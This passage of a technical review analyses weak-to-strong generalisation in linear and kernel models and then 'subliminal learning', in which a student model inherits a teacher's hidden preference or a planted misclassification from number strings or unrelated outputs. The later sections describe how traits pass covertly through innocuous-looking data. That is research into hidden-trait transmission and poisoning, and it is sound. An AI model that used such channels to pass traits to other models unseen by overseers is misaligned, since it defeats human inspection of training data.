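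Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study an extreme case where the teacher's accuracy tends to that of random guessing while the student's tends to 100%. Both models are minimum-norm interpolants trained to separate two classes. The inputs have Gaussian features, and the true label is the sign of one of them. In the student, this feature is one of s favoured features with variance λ, and the other features have variance of about 1. The teacher has a subset of the student's features, and its favoured features have a smaller variance, λ_T.

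The teacher trains on n true labels and then labels m new inputs for the student. Let D and D_T be the numbers of features that the student and the teacher have. All these quantities grow as powers of n. In this notation, the teacher ends up guessing if nλ_T² grows more slowly than D_T. By Theorem 3.2, the student's error tends to zero if m grows faster than

max(s, D/λ²) · D_T/(nλ_T).

The maximum is the number of true labels the student would need, and the other factor is how many times more it needs when the labels are weak. By the theorem, if m grows more slowly than the product of the two, the student is guessing too. The theorem also sets an upper limit on m.

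For example, suppose n = 100. The student has 10,000 features, 10 of which have variance 6.3, and the teacher has 1,000 features, with variance 2.5 for its favoured ones. The student would need about 250 true labels, so it would fail with the teacher's 100. The threshold for weak labels is about 1,000. These figures only illustrate the growth rates, because the theorem describes the limit of large n.

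A projection explains how the student can improve on its teacher. Wu and Sahai note that training on the teacher's real-valued scores instead of its hard labels would change only constants. The student can represent the teacher's function exactly, so let w_T be the displacement that would turn the student into the teacher. The student's minimum-norm interpolant is then

w_S = P_row w_T.

The row space of the student's training inputs tends to align with the directions in which the features vary most. With 1,500 labels in the example, the projection keeps on average 53% of the teacher's component along one of these directions and 15% along any other. The student's predictions therefore depend relatively more on the feature that determines the true label and less on the rest of what the teacher learned. The projection also scatters part of w_T into random directions, so the alignment has to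 be strong enough to outweigh this noise.

The student does better only because it has too few labels to recover the teacher. With 10,000 independent inputs, the row space would contain every direction and the student would be identical to the teacher. Wu and Sahai similarly expect the student to imitate the teacher when the labels far outnumber the features.

In their simulations with n = 50, the teacher's accuracy was close to chance, and the student's accuracy rose with the number of weak labels without a sudden jump. They argue that the sharp change predicted by the theory requires the true label to depend on exactly one of the favoured directions. Otherwise, more weak labels would move the error from one intermediate level to another.

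### Which errors carry over

Xue and colleagues allow more general features and ask how far the student falls short of what it could have learned from true labels. They split each model's features into a leading part, which the training data represent well, and a remainder that acts roughly like the weak directions above. For each model, let K_lead be the kernel matrix of its leading features on the student's n training inputs, and define

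P = K_lead(K_lead + cI)⁻¹.

The number c combines the explicit ridge penalty with the penalty that the remaining features induce. P keeps the patterns of labels that the leading features can express and shrinks the others. Write P_T for the teacher's matrix and P_S for the student's. Their Theorem 3.8 shows that the average squared difference on new inputs between the student trained on the teacher's labels and the student trained on the true labels y is close to

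‖P_S(I − P_T)y‖²/n.

The vector (I − P_T)y is the part of y that the teacher fails to learn. Applying P_S to it keeps the part that the student's leading features can express.

In the worked example, the label y is a Gaussian number with variance 1, and the student's leading feature is y itself. The teacher's leading feature is √0.6·y + √0.4·z, where z is an unrelated Gaussian number. The best prediction from this feature is 0.6y + 0.49z, which has a squared error of 0.4, with 0.16 from shrinking y and 0.24 from adding z. The student copies the shrinkage because it can express it with its leading feature. It can fit z on the training inputs only by using its many weak features, which don't affect its predictions on new inputs. Its squared error on new inputs is therefore 0.16, even though it fits the teacher's labels on the training inputs almost perfectly.

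If only the sign of y mattered, the student's remaining error would have no effect. The student predicts 0.6y, which always has the right sign, while the teacher gets the sign right about 78% of the time. This may be one reason weak-to-strong generalisation can look so impressive in classification.

If z were also one of the student's leading features, the student would copy all of the teacher's error. More expressive features can therefore make a student copy more of its teacher's error, even if they would help it learn from true labels.

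### Tests on 52 language models

The true labels may be unavailable in practice, so Xue and colleagues replace the formula with an upper bound. The bound uses the largest factor by which the matrix P_S(I − P_T) stretches any vector. To test whether this number predicts the student's error, they kept one student in each experiment and varied the teacher.

In one set of experiments, the student was NV-Embed-v2, a model that turns text into vectors, and 22 other embedding models were the teachers. The tasks were two sets of questions about basic moral concepts, and only a linear classifier on top of the embeddings was trained. In another set, the student was Qwen-7B and the teachers were 28 smaller language models. They learned to answer science questions, classify product reviews and answer questions about short passages, with all their weights trained for one pass through the data. (Xue and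 colleagues also tested 150 small transformers as teachers on predicting properties of molecules.)

In all these settings, teachers with a smaller overlap measure tended to have students with lower errors. For the fully fine-tuned models, the rank correlation was around 0.6 even with the worst choice of settings. Among the smaller teachers, model size was a poor predictor of student error, but the overlap measure still worked well.

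For the fully fine-tuned models, the headline correlations are the best of 98 combinations of settings for each dataset. Choosing the best combination requires some true labels to measure the students' errors, so the worst-case figure better indicates how well the measure would work without true labels. Because each experiment had only one student, the measure may also work partly by identifying good teachers, which could help any student.

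The fully fine-tuned models had no fixed features, so Xue and colleagues used the activations of all layers, recorded before fine-tuning. Last-layer embeddings gave worse results. The correlations show that the initial activations contain useful information about the outcome, but they don't show that the models stayed close to their linear approximations.

### Correcting a teacher that fits too much noise

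The student can also outperform its teacher by shrinking the weights it learns. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) study the case where both models use ridge regression on features that vary equally in all directions. They prove that the student cannot outperform the teacher if the teacher's penalty is at or above its best value. If the teacher's penalty is too weak, the student can sometimes compensate with its own penalty.

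Suppose the true displacement has length 1, the label noise has variance 1, and the teacher has twice as many examples as weights. Without a penalty, the teacher's weights equal the true ones plus noise, and their squared error is 1. A student with unlimited teacher-labelled inputs could halve these weights, reducing the error to 0.5. The teacher could have reached about 0.41 with the best penalty.

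When the student has fewer examples than weights, it usually needs at least a certain amount of penalty to win. The projection formula explains why. Without a penalty, the student's weights are again P_row w_T, but now the row space has no preferred directions. With m examples and p weights, the expected squared error is

(1 − m/p) · (error before fine-tuning) + (m/p) · (teacher's error).

This is a weighted average, so the student can beat the teacher only if the teacher is worse than a model with no fine-tuning. This limit doesn't apply to Wu and Sahai's student, because its row space favours the right direction. In a related result, Moniri and Hassani show that a student can beat even an optimally tuned teacher if the student's penalty varies by direction in a way that suits the task.

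### When the student sees a different mix of inputs

A teacher's errors also depend on which inputs it labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. The strong student's features separate the animal from its background better than the weak teacher's do. Let η_T be the share of unusual backgrounds in the teacher's training data, η_S the share in the student's, and η_test the share in the test data.

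If the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of inputs, their errors are proportional to

a + c(η_test − η_T)² for the teacher and 1 + c(η_S − η_T)² for the student.

The number a is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the teacher's background features, and c measures how much the teacher's features differ between the two kinds of background. With a = 2, c = 20, η_T = 0.4 and η_test = 0.5, the teacher's error is 2.2. The student's error is 1.0 if its inputs have the same mix of backgrounds as the teacher's, but 2.8 if only a tenth of them have unusual backgrounds.

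The teacher's errors partly cancel when averaged over the mix of backgrounds it was trained on. Over a different mix they cancel less, and the student learns the remaining error. More unlabelled inputs don't help, because they all contain the same bias.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with pairs of pretrained networks, training only the output layers. When the teacher had learned from imbalanced data, the student improved on it most reliably if its own inputs were just as imbalanced, and balancing those inputs reduced the gain. Collecting more balanced unlabelled data to remove a bias could therefore make the student worse, unless the teacher's training data are balanced too. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss less sensitive to wrong labels, raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

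### Must the student underfit?

These results seem to conflict on whether the student has to avoid fitting its teacher's labels exactly. In the work of Wu and Sahai and of Xue and colleagues, the student can fit every label and still do better than its teacher. But Moniri and Hassani report that Medvedev and colleagues found early stopping essential in random-feature networks when the student was much wider than the teacher.

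Liu and colleagues take an intermediate position, arguing that the student needs no penalty if its features lie in a few directions, but needs a penalty or early stopping if they also have a long tail of weak directions. The second claim is too strong as a general rule, because Wu and Sahai's model and Xue and colleagues' model both have such a tail and need neither a penalty nor early stopping. The tail can itself act as a penalty, as in the example with 100,000 weak directions. In Xue and colleagues' formula, the explicit penalty and the tail's contribution add up to c. If the tail contributes too little, the student needs an explicit penalty.

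The first half of the claim isn't evidence for exact fitting either. Liu and colleagues' student model is trained on more examples than it has effective features, so it generally can't fit all its teacher's labels, even without a penalty.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens on the training inputs. In all of these linear models, when a student beats its teacher, the student's leading features leave part of the teacher's error unfitted. Whether weak features then fit that part on the training inputs matters much less. With unlimited labels, a student that can express its teacher exactly will learn to reproduce it unless something prevents this, which would explain why early stopping matters for very wide students.

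### Subliminal learning as a projection

In weak-to-strong training, the teacher's labels are about the task the student is meant to learn. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also pick up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate strings of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

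The linear model offers a simple explanation if the teacher and the student start from the same weights θ₀. Suppose the teacher has moved by w_T. The student trains to match the teacher on some set of outputs, and Ψ is the feature matrix of those outputs, with one row for each. Before training, the student's outputs differ from the teacher's by Ψw_T, so this is the student's target residual. The minimum-norm solution is

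w_S = Ψ⁺Ψw_T = P w_T,

where P projects onto the row space of Ψ. The student's displacement is the part of the teacher's displacement that affects the matched outputs. It doesn't matter why the teacher moved or whether the outputs have anything to do with it. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the same formula with a small ridge term.

On any other input x, the student's output changes by φ(x)·P w_T. In the running example, the teacher learns the displacement (2, −1, 1), which changes its two task outputs by 3 and 0, as required. Suppose the student never sees the task and only matches the teacher on other outputs:

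| Features of matched outputs | Student's displacement | Change in task outputs | Squared error on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 9 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, −1) | 10 |
| (1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 9 |
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | (2, −1, 1) | (3, 0) | 0 |

Training on a single unrelated output can transfer most of the task, and training on three outputs with linearly independent feature vectors transfers all of it. Training on the output with features (1, 1, −1) transfers nothing because the teacher's displacement is orthogonal to that vector.

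### What the one-step theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for single steps, without assuming that the network stays linear over a whole run. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss L. The student, starting from the teacher's original weights, then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher on any inputs. To first order, the student's step never increases L.

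To see why, let g be the gradient of L at the shared starting point. The teacher moves by w_T = −η_T g, and the student moves by ηΨᵀΨw_T. The loss L therefore changes by about

g·w_S = −ηη_T‖Ψg‖²,

which is never positive. If the student instead trains until it matches the teacher, P replaces ηΨᵀΨ and the change is −η_T‖Pg‖², which is never positive either. In the linear model, the guarantee therefore still holds for a fully trained student.

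It does not hold for a fully trained teacher, as shown in the third row of the table, where the student's error on the task rises from 9 to 10. In the teacher, lowering the second weight only cancelled a side effect of raising the third. The student copied the decrease in the second weight but not the increase in the third. The projection guarantees that the student ends no further from the teacher's weights than it started, but moving closer to them doesn't always reduce its error on the teacher's task.

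A single step can also point in a very different direction from w_T, because ΨᵀΨ stretches some directions much more than others. Chen and colleagues observed this in the Qwen2.5-7B experiment described earlier, where the teacher's trait was a known vector. Gradients from full output probabilities and from sampled words pointed in nearly the same direction, but both aligned poorly with the vector. After many steps, training on full probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, while training on sampled words fell well short even with tens of thousands.

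This is because continued training undoes the distortion but, as with other noisy labels, also amplifies the noise along directions with small eigenvalues. More data reduces this noise, and sampling more answers to the same 500 prompts worked as well as adding new prompts. So in this experiment the student needed large datasets to average out noise, not to cover more of the row space.

### A kernel account and its experiments

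*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the effect using the kernel. The network has one hidden layer and two sets of outputs, one for classifying handwritten digits and a "ghost" set with no task. The teacher learns to classify the digits, and the student then learns to match the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise.

Let M be the block of the tangent kernel that links the task outputs on a digit to the ghost outputs on a noise input. After one teacher step on the digit and one student step on the noise, the student's task outputs change by

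−ηη_T MMᵀ∇ℓ,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its task outputs. MMᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, so the change never points uphill. This is the one-step theorem expressed in terms of outputs. The two sets of outputs have separate final weights, so M can be non-zero only because of the hidden layer they share. The accuracies on digits fit this:

| Student | Accuracy |
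|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher, all weights trained | 75.16% |
| Same start, only the hidden layer trained | 73.11% |
| Same start, only the ghost output weights trained | 8.37% |
| Different start, all weights trained | 9.52% |
| No training | 8.37% |

For longer training, Li and colleagues split the change into a term of the form MMᵀ and further terms that come from other training examples and from changing features. They argue that the further terms average out over time, but in the third row of the earlier table, the terms from different examples don't. In their measurements, more than half of the student's steps pointed in a direction that reduces the task loss, but they observed this in one network, and the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

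They also found that accuracy rose sharply as the number of ghost outputs went from 1 to 10 and then levelled off. They attribute this to the rank of M, which cannot exceed the number of ghost outputs. But that limit applies to each noise input separately. Different inputs generally have different gradients, so the gradients of a single ghost output across thousands of inputs could still span a large space. The rank limit alone therefore doesn't explain why one ghost output transfers so little.

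Random noise inputs transferred more than real digits did. This makes sense if noise produces more varied gradients, because a larger row space preserves more of the teacher's displacement.

In the same paper's tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a teacher with a hidden preference for cats generated number sequences. A student trained on them named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student of an unbiased teacher. The preference transferred less when the teacher's prompts were gibberish (63.1%) or medical questions (34.3%) instead of numbers. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that less constrained inputs lead to more transfer. But gibberish is hardly more constrained than numbers, and they did not measure the kernel in this model, so the result is only loosely connected to the theory.

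Zhang and Chen tested the projection more directly. They trained networks on both digits and pictures of clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the same clean network and matched only the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. Before training the student, they computed what share of the teacher's change, measured along the gradient for the confusion, would survive the projection:

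| Network | Share that survives the projection | Student's confusion rate relative to the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | About 0 | About 0 |
| Small fully connected network | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Simulated quantum circuit | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The projection ranks the networks correctly but underestimates how much of the confusion transfers. A confusion rate counts wrong answers and doesn't change in proportion to the outputs, so an exact match would be surprising. In separate experiments with auxiliary outputs and noise, the student's performance rose and then fell as the teacher's displacement grew. Zhang and Chen attribute the fall to the failure of the linear approximation.

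### Why the starting weights have to match

Suppose the teacher starts from θ_A and the student from θ_B, with feature matrices Ψ_A and Ψ_B for the matched outputs. The student's target residual is now

f_A − f_B + Ψ_A w_T,

where f_A and f_B are the two models' initial outputs. The first two terms have nothing to do with what the teacher learned, and they may be much larger than the last one. Even if they cancel, the student's displacement is Ψ_B⁺Ψ_A w_T, and Ψ_B⁺Ψ_A is not a projection. It can send the teacher's displacement in any direction.

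In the running example, the teacher's displacement raises an output with features (1, 0, 0) by 2. If the same output has features (−1, 0, 0) in the student, the student moves by (−2, 0, 0) to match it. If the student has the same task features as the teacher, its squared error on the task then rises from 9 to 25. With random starting weights, such mismatches are as likely to hurt as to help, which fits the chance-level accuracy in the digit experiment. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between language models built on different base models.

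Weak-to-strong generalisation doesn't need the two models to share an initialisation, because the student trains on the task itself. An answer about a film review has the same meaning for both models, whereas how training on an unrelated output affects the task depends on each model's weights.

### Tokens or activations?

Other researchers explain subliminal learning in language models without using weight displacements. Zur and colleagues (2025) attribute it to "token entanglement", in which raising the probability of a word such as "owl" also raises the probabilities of certain unrelated tokens. Schrodi and colleagues attribute it to rare positions in the text where a biased teacher and an unbiased teacher would choose different tokens.

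These accounts are partly compatible with the linear model. Entanglement between two tokens would appear as a non-zero kernel entry between their outputs, and teachers diverge at the positions where Ψw_T is large enough to change which token is chosen. But particular tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because the digit classifier has no tokens, and Li and colleagues also transferred the preference for cats by training the student to match the teacher's internal activations. When the student matched only two to five of the 3,584 coordinates, chosen at random, it named cats in 50% to 63% of its answers.

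That result better fits the account of Blank and colleagues (2026), who argue that a trait acts like a steering vector (a fixed vector added to the model's activations) and that the student learns this vector from the teacher's outputs. If the trait is this simple, a few coordinates measured on many inputs could be enough to identify it. Chen and colleagues cannot test this account because they build the vector into their teacher.

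The two explanations differ most clearly when the teacher's preference comes from an instruction in its prompt. The teacher's weights then haven't moved, so there is no w_T to project. The student still has a target residual, the change the instruction makes to the outputs, and the linear model still gives the minimum-norm displacement that fits it. But this displacement may not reproduce the preference on other questions. The steering account covers this case if the instruction shifts the activations in roughly the same way on every input, so that a change in the student's weights can imitate the shift.
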